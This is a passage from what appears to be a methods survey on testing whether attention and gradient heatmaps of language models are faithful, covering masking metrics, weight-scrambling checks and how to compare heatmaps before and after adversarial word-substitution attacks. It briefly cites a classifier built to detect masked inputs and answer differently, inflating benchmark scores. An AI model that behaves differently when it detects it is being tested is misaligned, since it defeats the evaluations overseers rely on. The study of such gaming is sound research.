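| In random order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The losses in the first row add up to 1.69, so the map's AOPC is 1.69 / 6 = 0.28. The random order's AOPC is 0.49 / 6 = 0.08. A gap like this means the map's top tokens, taken together, mattered more to the prediction than tokens drawn at random. It doesn't show that the order within the top group is right.

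Redundant words can distort either measure. Suppose that in the earlier "dull and lifeless" example, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 if it reads either adjective and 0.5 if it reads neither. A map that marks only "dull" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because "lifeless" keeps the probability at 0.9. Marking both adjectives raises comprehensiveness to 0.4. Marking every word in the review does too, even though such a map doesn't show which words mattered. Two maps' scores are therefore comparable only if both maps mark the same number of tokens.

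A heatmap's raw score also means little without a random map's score for comparison. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention did worse than random, at 0.583 against 0.487. The best method was LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on many altered copies of the text. It scored 0.437 on comprehensiveness and 0.389 on sufficiency. LIME has an advantage here because it finds important words in much the same way that the test checks them.

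### Masked text is unfamiliar to the model

When a model trained on whole sentences loses confidence on a text with half the words missing, the cause may be that the input is unlike its training data, not that those particular words are gone. The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the missing words. In a test of GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the tokens that attention ranked highest and compared them with random sets of the same size. The attention ranking won 59.8% of the comparisons when they deleted the other words, but only 12.9% when they replaced them with an "unknown" token.

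*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an extreme case, a classifier with an added algorithm that detects masked text and answers differently when it finds any. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score on ordinary text stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of random token scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65. An ordinary model has no such algorithm, but it may also react to masking in ways unrelated to the heatmap.

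One remedy is ROAR (Hooker et al., 2019), which also removes the top-ranked tokens from the training data and trains a new model on what is left, so that masked text is no longer unfamiliar. But the score then describes the new model, which may have learned to use words that the old one ignored. This is a serious drawback in an attack study, because the attack may not work on the new model. F-Fidelity (2025) instead fine-tunes the existing model on masked text, which takes less compute but still changes the model under study.

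### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Another remedy is to mask less abruptly. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed two metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, that use each token's score as a probability. For Soft-NS (sufficiency), a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and otherwise has it set to zero. For Soft-NC (comprehensiveness), the same token loses its embedding 80% of the time. Both compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

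$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a distance between two probability distributions, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is set to zero. Higher values are better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that metrics such as Soft-NS give better results to maps with high scores overall. A map that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, so the model answers much as before. On IMDB film reviews, a random map scored higher on Soft-NS than attention did (0.132 against 0.052) because it kept more words (80 on average against 17).

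Their correction, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If three tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.09 and 0 and the target is 0.4, then $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the new scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The order stays the same, and any other map with the same target also keeps 40% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. These are the averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

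| Method | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | **0.619** | 0.416 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × embedding | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | **0.420** |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, DeepLIFT compares the model's activations with those for a reference input, and Value Zeroing blanks out one token at a time inside the model. Random scores beat three of the seven methods on π-Soft-NC.

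The ranking depends on both the model and the test. On the two smaller models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, raw attention came between fourth and seventh of nine methods on these metrics. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's gradient-weighted method, had the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models. But they tuned the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model, using the same scores they report, while most rival methods ran with default settings. When the test was ordinary deletion, Value Zeroing came first on the smaller Llama and raw attention came first on Mistral.

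Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, meaning that more than about half the words remained. This is worrying for readers of heatmaps, who look at the few brightest tokens, because the maps had little or no advantage when only a few words were kept. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need more context to do these tasks or the maps rank the wrong tokens highest.

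Soft masking does not remove the original objection, as they acknowledge, because text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike natural text. It also lets the model redistribute its attention over the remaining tokens. In a second version of the test, they froze the attention weights at their original values, so that only the content of the masked tokens changed. Several methods then consistently beat raw attention.

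### Random maps as a baseline

Basu and Chakraborty's ICE keeps hard masking but applies it to random tokens too, on the reasoning that strange input should hurt both alike. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ the score with only the top tokens, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty input. In their example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" it is 72% confident, and with no text 50%, so the map retains 0.22 / 0.28 = 79% of the signal. The test then draws 50 random token sets of the same size. If the map scores higher than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

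A win rate of 92% gives a $p$-value of (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10, by Basu and Chakraborty's own formula. For a single text, that result could still be luck. The same uncertainty applies to a printed pair of heatmaps, even when somebody has tested both.

They ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 500 texts from each of four English datasets. They masked the other words in two ways. Deletion removes them, while infill replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. The table shows some win rates for attention averaged over all layers and heads.

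| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

In the first row, the same heatmaps look excellent under one kind of masking and worse than random under the other. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting them only when the two agree, as the results for Qwen do. This is sensible, although two flawed tests can agree by accident.

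Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Four of these used attention and 14 used gradients. Nine of the 18 win rates were 45% or above, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the paper's confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points either way. But some failures were clear, as in four short film reviews where the gradient map of Llama 3.1 8B ranked a word such as "a" highest, did not highlight the adjectives and did worse than every random set.

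Basu and Chakraborty used e-SNLI, in which people marked the words that justify each label, to compare each map's win rate with its overlap with the marked words. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for both attention and gradients. So maps that matched the human choice more closely were no more likely to pass the test, at least on this dataset. Noise may partly explain this, because the win rate for a single text is a rough measure and several of these maps did little better than chance overall. The result is still consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgement.

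### Scrambling the model's weights

A heatmap is supposed to show what a particular model has learned, so it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputing the map. They randomized all the layers at once, one after another until all were random, or one at a time with the others left intact. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. If training produced the weights 3 and 1 and randomizing turns them into −0.5 and 2, the map changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 2)$, as it should.

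Researchers usually compare the old and new maps by rank correlation, and a low value is a pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two image methods that failed, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The second combines Grad-CAM with the first, so it differs from plain Grad-CAM. A related test trains a second model on shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ from the original model's.

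A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. It doesn't show that the map marks the right tokens.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran the test on BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, with four datasets. They scrambled only the classifier on top of the transformer. For comparison, they trained a second classifier from different random starting values, and it made nearly the same predictions as the first. The table gives the average overlap between the top quarters of two maps, which is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Unrelated maps would overlap by about 14%.

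| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates each token's contribution by running the model on many subsets of the text. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained classifier from a scrambled one. The gradient's length marked about the same tokens for both classifiers.

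These maps also beat a random order in a masking test of the scrambled model, which Zafar and colleagues count as a second failure. That is less convincing, because the scrambled model still computes its output from the words, and a good map should highlight the words that output depends on.

By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that Integrated Gradients maps of a BERT classifier looked arbitrary once the scrambling reached the model's layers. The results probably differ because the studies scrambled different amounts of the model. Attention maps are an extreme case, since BERT computes its attention weights before the classifier runs, so scrambling only the classifier cannot change them.

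Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why a faithful map may have to stay partly the same when a model's upper layers are scrambled. Write the model as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ ignores some part of the input, no $g$ can recover it, so that part's score should be near zero both before and after scrambling. Connections that skip layers also limit how much the map should change. In ResNet-34, an image network, scrambling one layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, and the map rightly changed little. Transformers have the same kind of connection in the residual stream.

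Binder and colleagues also prove that pure noise does extremely well on the test, since two random maps have nothing in common. Guided Backpropagation failed the test but was clearly better than plain gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect. Small technical choices also affect the result, as Integrated Gradients failed when researchers discarded the signs of its scores and passed when they kept them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both pass a version with specially designed tasks.

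These criticisms all come from studies of image networks, but the arguments also apply to text. If scrambling all of a model's weights changes its answers but not the heatmap, it is reasonable to discard the heatmap. We can conclude very little from a partial change in the heatmap after scrambling only some of the weights, and the test can't rank heatmap methods.

### A password hidden in a long text

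Masking and scrambling both lack a known right answer. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented a test that supplies one. They hid a sentence with an invented password, "Yin", in a long unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed a map for the token "Yin" and measured the share of the total score on tokens that mattered:

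$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}$$

They tested seven existing methods on Llama 2 7B and reported results for six of them on two other models. The table gives some of the hit ratios, in per cent, for texts of about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

| Method | Llama 2, 1K | Llama 2, 4K | Mistral, 1K | Mistral, 10K |
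|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Length of the gradient | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Gradient × embedding | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| ABO | **41.75** | **18.83** | **45.34** | **15.43** |

AtMan suppresses attention token by token, and AT2 learns how attention relates to a token's effect. Even at 1,000 tokens, these methods put about four fifths of the score on irrelevant text. Much of it fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods collapse on long inputs.

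The collapse in the first row is less severe than it looks, because the relevant tokens make up a smaller share of a longer text. Even if a map scored every token equally, its hit ratio would fall from 7.20% at 1,000 tokens to 0.72% at 10,000. AT2's hit ratio was 2.8 times that baseline at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000. In a text of 10,000 tokens, 72 relevant ones could each score eight times as much as any distractor and still hold only 5.5% of the total. The gradient maps on Llama 2 did fail. At 4,000 tokens, the hit ratio was barely above the baseline for the gradient norm and below it for gradient × embedding.

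A ranking with a low hit ratio can still be useful. In a separate test on questions about long documents, Zhang and colleagues deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores. Qwen3-14B still answered 41.0% of the questions correctly with the gradient's ranking, against 3.6% with equal scores. On long inputs, claims about totals, such as "attention on the relevant passage fell by half", become unreliable because many tiny scores on irrelevant tokens can add up to more than all the other scores.

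ABO is their own method. It searches for the extra attention that would make the answer more likely and penalises spreading it widely, which suits a measure that rewards concentrated maps. The test didn't include gradient-weighted attention methods like Grad-SAM. It also covers only tasks where the answer is copied from the text, so it can't show how well a map would do on a film review.

### Testing on attacked text as well

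Researchers normally run all these tests on ordinary text, but an attacker searches for inputs on which the model behaves unusually. An average over ordinary inputs is weak evidence about those. Even harmless rewording can change a test's result. When Basu and Chakraborty rephrased the prompt for GPT-2's film-review task, attention's win rate fell from 72.7% to 43.4%. GPT-2 did the task badly with both prompts, so a better model might vary less.

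The model's confidence is one reason to expect a difference between clean and attacked texts. When the model is so confident on a clean text that its output has levelled off, gradients can be close to zero even for decisive words. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the model just past the decision boundary, where gradients are larger. The same method may therefore understate words' influence on the clean text and measure it fairly well on the attacked one, which alone would make the two maps differ.

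Low confidence also distorts the masking test, because removing almost any word can shift the probability when an input is near the boundary between two labels. Suppose the clean map has an AOPC of 0.28 against 0.08 for random scores, while the attacked map has 0.21 against 0.20. The attacked map scores barely higher than random, so it contains almost no information about which tokens mattered, and subtracting one map from the other would mostly add noise. Without the random scores for comparison, both maps would seem to pass.

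The test also has to measure the same class that the heatmap explains. The ERASER formulas use the predicted class, which changes when an attack succeeds. If both maps in a figure explain the logit of "negative", both tests have to measure the probability of "negative", even though the model predicts "positive" after the attack. A map that explains "positive" needs a separate test using that class's probability.

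Any published comparison of this kind should therefore report the masking results separately for clean and attacked texts, over many pairs. It should mask the same number of tokens throughout, use at least two ways of masking, and include random scores for each. The hidden-password test is easy to adapt by attacking the prompt and checking whether the map for the model's new answer still puts its score on the text that produced that answer.

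## Comparing two heatmaps: a worked example, common errors and controls

Two heatmaps can each pass a masking test and still be misleading when compared, for instance because the software computed them for different classes or scaled their colours differently. An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this happens.

### An invented attack on one attention head

Suppose a model classifies a film review using a single attention head, which combines information from a start token, "film" and "brilliant". A token's contribution per unit of attention is how much it would add to the target score if its attention weight were 1. The score is the sum of each token's weight times this contribution, and the model classifies the review as positive if the score is above zero. The attack replaces "brilliant" with "splendid". A human reader finds the review just as favourable, but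 the model now classifies it as negative.

| | Start token | "film" | "brilliant" / "splendid" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Clean: contribution per unit | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | |
| Clean: product | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| Attacked: attention weight | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Attacked: contribution per unit | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | |
| Attacked: product | 0 | 0.05 | −0.40 | **−0.35** |

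The contribution per unit is also the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight, so the products are the gradient-weighted attention for "positive", before any ReLU. The score is the sum of these products, so each product is exactly what its token adds to it. Any misreading therefore comes from the comparison, not the maps.

### Explaining the same class in both maps

With the ReLU, the map for "positive" goes from (0, 0.10, 0.40) to (0, 0.05, 0). "Splendid" scores zero, which wrongly suggests that the word that changed the prediction had no effect. If the second map instead explains "negative", the new prediction, every gradient changes sign and the map for the same run of the model is (0, 0, 0.40). "Splendid" then scores as high as "brilliant" did, which suggests that replacing the word made no difference.

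Users can easily switch the target class by accident. According to pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the library explains the highest-scoring category if the user doesn't specify one. The instructions for Chefer and colleagues' code, copied on ecosyste.ms, describe the same default, as does the documentation of Transformers Interpret, a library for text models. Because a successful attack changes the top class, the default settings explain one class before the attack and another after it, while for a failed attack they explain the same class both times. The defaults can therefore make successful attacks look more disruptive than failed ones, even if both changed the model's internal numbers equally.

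Changing the target class can greatly change a heatmap, even without an attack. The Transformers Interpret documentation lists word scores for one short text under each of an emotion classifier's seven labels. The word "frightening" scores 0.95 for "fear", −0.41 for "anger" and −0.81 for "disgust".

The control is to explain the original class in both maps. This is enough with two classes and a single score, because a map for the other class only reverses the signs. With more classes, the original logit can stay the same while another rises above it. Suppose a news classifier's logit for "sport" is 3 before and after an attack, while the logit for "business" rises from 2 to 4. The map for "sport" may hardly change. A better target is the logit for "sport" minus the logit for "business", which falls from 1 to −1.

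For a decoder model, the equivalent is the logit of the original answer's token minus the logit of the new answer's token, at the first position where the two answers differ. Later positions are harder to compare because the model's input then also includes the different tokens it has generated.

### Signs and colour scales

Even with a fixed target, the ReLU removes the −0.40. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues display maps either as absolute values or with different colours for positive and negative scores. In the invented example, the absolute values are (0, 0.10, 0.40) and (0, 0.05, 0.40), so the changed word looks the same in both maps although its effect has reversed. With two colours, it goes from strongly positive to strongly negative. The signed differences are 0, −0.05 and −0.80, which add up to −0.85, the fall in the score. A signed map for one fixed target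 is therefore the most informative here.

The next error is to scale each map separately. Copies of pytorch-grad-cam's scaling function on Hugging Face and in the aitlas library subtract a map's minimum and then divide by its maximum. Scaling the two maps for "positive" this way raises "film" from 0.25 to 1, although its raw score has halved. The figure seems to show the model's reliance shifting from "brilliant" to "film", but "film" only became the highest score left on the map.

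The function also adds 0.0000001 to the maximum to avoid dividing by zero. This is so small that a map whose highest score is 0.00001 still reaches 99% of full colour. The function converts the attacked review's signed scores to (0.89, 1, 0), so the start token is bright although it contributes nothing.

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) lists another common method, which divides each map by its sum. That would give "film" a score of 0.2 before the attack and 1 after it, and would hide the fall in the total from 0.50 to 0.05.

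Heatmaps that are to be compared should share a scale. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, drew heatmaps for photographs of diseased and damaged grain. They note that separate scaling gives the highest value in every map the same shade, even when those values differ drastically. They instead divided all the maps from one method by the 99th percentile of the whole set, rather than the maximum, so that a few outliers would not make everything else look faint. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a study of maps for visual concepts, reports that scaling each image separately substantially increased the colour on images used as negative examples.

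With a shared maximum of 0.40, "film" correctly fades from 0.25 to 0.125. On a map of raw attention, the start token would be the outlier, and its weight of 0.70 would leave both words pale. Setting the scale by the ordinary words makes more sense.

Tětková and colleagues also assume that score sizes are comparable across inputs. This is doubtful when the target is a probability, because its gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. A logit is therefore the safer target.

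### More attention or different content

A map of raw attention has neither a target nor signs, so it avoids some of these errors. In the example, it shows that attention to the changed word doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. It is tempting to conclude that the attack worked by drawing attention to "splendid". Combining the weights from one run with the contributions from the other tests this:

| Score | Old contributions | New contributions |
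|---|---|---|
| Old attention weights | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| New attention weights | 0.85 | −0.35 |

The new contributions turn the answer negative even with the old attention weights. The new weights alone would have made the model more confident that the review was positive. The attention shift was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to change the answer.

It still had an effect, but the size and even the sign depend on what it is combined with. If $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the old weight and contribution of token $j$, and $\Delta$ marks a change, the fall in the score splits into three parts:

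$$\Delta y = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, c_j}_{0.35} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, \Delta c_j}_{-0.60} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta c_j}_{-0.60}$$

The last part comes from both changes together: the model gives more attention to a word whose contribution has also changed. A claim such as "the attention shift explains 30% of the fall" therefore depends on which parts one assigns to attention. Restoring the old attention weights in the attacked run would raise the score by 0.25, about 30% of the loss, but the answer would still be negative.

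In a real transformer, the two mixed results require running the model on one text with attention weights copied from the other.

### Matching tokens to words

"Brilliant" and "splendid" each count as one token in the example, but real attacks often change the number of tokens, especially when they misspell words. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives an example in which "boston", a single token, is misspelled as "bosfon" and splits into "bo", "sf" and "on". Every later word then shifts two positions, so a program that subtracts the maps position by position will compare the word after "boston" with the fragment "sf".

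Splitting can also reverse the direction of a shift. If "boston" receives 0.30 of the attention and the three pieces of "bosfon" receive 0.12 each, each piece is dimmer than the original word, but together they receive 0.36.

The control is to combine the pieces into words before comparing. Some software makes this possible. For example, the text-classification library documented in InseeFrLab's *Model Explainability* returns a word number and character positions for every token. Adding the pieces' scores and averaging them can give very different results. In an example from Transformers Interpret, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question about Berlin's population, and the tokeniser splits "3,520,031" into six pieces. Their scores add up to 0.24, the same as the score for "inhabitants", but their average is 0.04, about the same as the score for "has".

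For attention received and gradient-weighted attention, the scores of a word's pieces should be added, because a head sums what it takes from each piece. For attention given, the pieces' rows should be averaged, because each row already sums to 1.

An inserted or deleted word has no counterpart in the other text, so its score can't be compared directly. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* by allowing only substitutions in their attack. If an attack adds text, one can compare the scores of the shared words and report the total score of the added text separately. If an attack reorders the input, scores have to be matched by content rather than position, as when Dong and colleagues summed attention by table cell.

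### Layers and examples chosen afterwards

A single text has many possible Grad-CAM maps, so a researcher who looks at several layers before choosing one will probably find a dramatic shift. Suppose an ordinary edit produces a striking difference in any given layer 10% of the time. If the 12 layers varied independently, at least one would show a striking difference in $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, of cases. Real layers are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still higher than 10%.

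Layers also differ in how easily their attention changes. Ivankay and colleagues searched for word substitutions that would change BERT's attention weights without changing its answer. They ran the search separately for each of the 144 heads, replacing up to 20% of the words. Attention in the later layers tended to change more. A large shift in a late layer may therefore reflect the general sensitivity of late layers rather than anything particular to the attack.

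The layer should be chosen before the comparison, for example by running masking tests on other texts. Averaging over layers, which pytorch-grad-cam suggests to users who aren't sure which layer to use, also avoids having to choose one, but it can dilute a change that happens in only one layer.

Choosing examples requires the same discipline. If 5% of 200 successful attacks produce, by chance, a pair of maps that fits the author's explanation, the author has ten pairs to choose from. Selecting examples at random before computing any maps prevents this. Another option is to print the pair with the sample's median distance alongside the most extreme pair.

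### Control edits and failed attacks

Even a correctly drawn and randomly chosen pair doesn't show whether the shift was unusual. Suppose someone replaces "brilliant" with "superb", and the attention weights become 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, just as they did with "splendid". If the contribution of "superb" is 3, the score is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and the review stays positive. The same attention shift can therefore occur whether or not the answer changes, so it cannot by itself explain the change under attack. The signed gradient-weighted map does distinguish the two edits, with 0.60 for "superb" and −0.40 for "splendid".

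Control edits of this kind are easy to produce. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts stayed high after random synonym swaps, at various substitution rates. Random swaps in attacked texts also often restored the correct answer, so a further comparison could test whether the heatmap returns to its clean form in those cases.

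Ivankay and colleagues used a baseline attack that chose words and synonyms at random but obeyed the same restrictions as the real attack, such as keeping the part of speech. They also randomised only one of the two choices, and found that the choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word. A control that replaces the same words as the attack, but with different synonyms, is therefore more informative than one that edits other parts of the text.

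The control also has to use the same kind of edit as the attack. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) describes searches for misspellings and synonyms that change an explanation but not the prediction. The misspellings changed the explanations slightly more than the synonyms did, so comparing a misspelling attack with harmless synonyms could exaggerate the attack's effect.

Both the attack and the control also need a check that they preserve the text's meaning, since a change in meaning could explain the difference between their heatmaps. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that word-embedding similarity, a common automatic filter, cannot easily detect some types of invalid substitution.

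Failed attacks are another baseline, and the attack program has already produced them. They are often plentiful. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025), attacks on a Polish version of BERT succeeded on average between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on the dataset. Attacks probably fail more often on texts where the model was already confident, so the successful and failed attacks being compared should have similar scores before the attack.

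When an attack swaps one word at a time, the text just before the final swap is a closer match for the successful attack, because it differs by only one word and still gets the original answer. The comparison should include the target score, since a fall from 0.02 to −0.02 changes the label but barely changes the model's output.

A large shift under control edits can be read in two ways. Some researchers take it as a sign that the explanation method is unreliable. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model may have reached the same answer in a different way. They argue that an unchanged answer is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because even a model that guessed at random between two classes would repeat its answer half the time. This is a fair defence of the method. But whichever reading is right, the shift under attack does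 not account for the changed answer if equally large shifts on the same words often leave the answer unchanged.

### Distances over a whole sample

Comparing attacks with controls requires a measure of the distance between two maps. On five datasets, Ivankay and colleagues used Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations and the overlap between the top 10%, 30% and 50% of tokens. They also grouped the texts by the share of words changed, because not every text reaches a 20% limit. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* uses the largest change in any single score and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions and −1 when they are exact opposites.

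The earlier choices about signs and special tokens carry over into these numbers. This is how the invented example scores:

| Maps compared | Cosine similarity | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted, signed, for "positive" | −0.93 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-weighted, absolute values | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Raw attention, all three tokens | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Raw attention, without the start token | 0.80 | 0.10 |

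The attack either reversed the map or left it almost unchanged, depending on the row. Cosine similarity and the correlations also ignore overall size. If every score fell to a tenth of its value, they would still show a perfect match, so at least one measure should depend on the raw scores. Two shifts of equal size can affect different words, so it also helps to report the change on the words that the claim is about.

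For each text, the attack's distance $D$ can then be ranked among the distances $D_1, \dots, D_K$ of $K$ control edits:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : D_k \geq D\}}{K + 1}$$

This has the same form as the formula in Basu and Chakraborty's masking test. With 19 control edits, an attack that shifts the map more than all of them gets a $p$ of 0.05. If attacks had no special effect on the map, about ten of 200 texts would still reach that value by chance. The evidence for an effect is therefore the number of texts that reach it, which a single printed pair of heatmaps can't show.

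### How people read coloured text

A correct figure can still give readers the wrong impression. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded red. The participants believed that the shading explained a model's judgement of sentiment, but its strength was random. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. A statistical model then separated the effect of the colour from other influences on the 7,500 ratings.

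Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. But for the same shade, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were lower in longer sentences, higher for words with strong positive or negative sentiment, and rose over the session. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly rated words by how much they themselves would have relied on them. One participant gave a full stop only a 3 despite its red shading, unsure why a full stop would matter.

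They repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and then in English with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. In both English studies, the rating also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, which suggests that people judge colours relative to each other. The German study did not confirm this effect of rank.

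None of these studies showed two maps side by side, and the participants were not researchers, so applying the results to attack figures takes some extrapolation. The biases are still relevant. If an attack replaces "good" with "pleasant", the new word looks more important at the same shade because it is longer. If one word darkens, the words around it may seem to fade.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 people and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. When the scores were random, a moderately coloured word seemed closer in importance to its left neighbour if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Unrelated neighbours made the contrast seem stronger. With real scores the pattern was different, so there is no simple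 correction. An attack on one word can therefore change how important the next word looks, even if the next word's score stays the same.

Readers may also be unsure what the colours describe. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a fake-review detector, most participants judged word highlighting negatively. One thought it showed "whether the review is good", rather than something about the model. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students tried a tool with three kinds of explanation, and the token heatmap had the lowest median ease-of-use rating, 3 out of 5. Someone who misreads an attack figure this way could think the colour on "splendid" means the word is negative, when it marks the model's mistake.

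Bar charts solve part of the problem. Schuff and colleagues tested them in their third study, with one bar per word and a fixed range from 0 to 1. The effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of a word's rank within its sentence remained. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the predicted biases, which removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. A before-and-after figure that uses bars on one shared axis and prints the raw scores for the changed words avoids the word-length bias and relies less on the reader's judgement of colour.

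## What published comparisons under attack have found

The sports-table example suits these controls because Dong and colleagues printed both of Llama's answers in full. Attention on the correct competition fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032. They attribute this fall to misdirected retrieval, but the two answers are also consistent with another explanation.

### Attention during a longer answer

Given the original table, Llama writes a 49-word answer. It starts by writing that it will compare the averages, and its last sentence, which is 15 words long, gives the figure of 62,202 and the State of Origin series. Given the reordered table, Llama writes about 110 words. It copies seven of the nine rows, with misspelled names and garbled figures, and ends by giving the maximum average attendance as 62.

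No other attendance figure in the table starts with 62. Llama had also copied the State of Origin row, with the attendance as "62.202", so it had found the right row. But it didn't finish the number or name the competition as its answer. Both answers got full marks for word overlap because both contain "State of Origin series". The language model Dong and colleagues used as a judge gave the attacked answer 0.1 out of 1.

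Copying the other rows could lower the average attention on the correct cells without any misdirection. Dong and colleagues did not specify how they combined the values for the answer's tokens. Suppose they averaged them. Suppose also that every word about the State of Origin row gives 0.05 of its attention to the cell with that name, and every other word gives it none. The averages would then be

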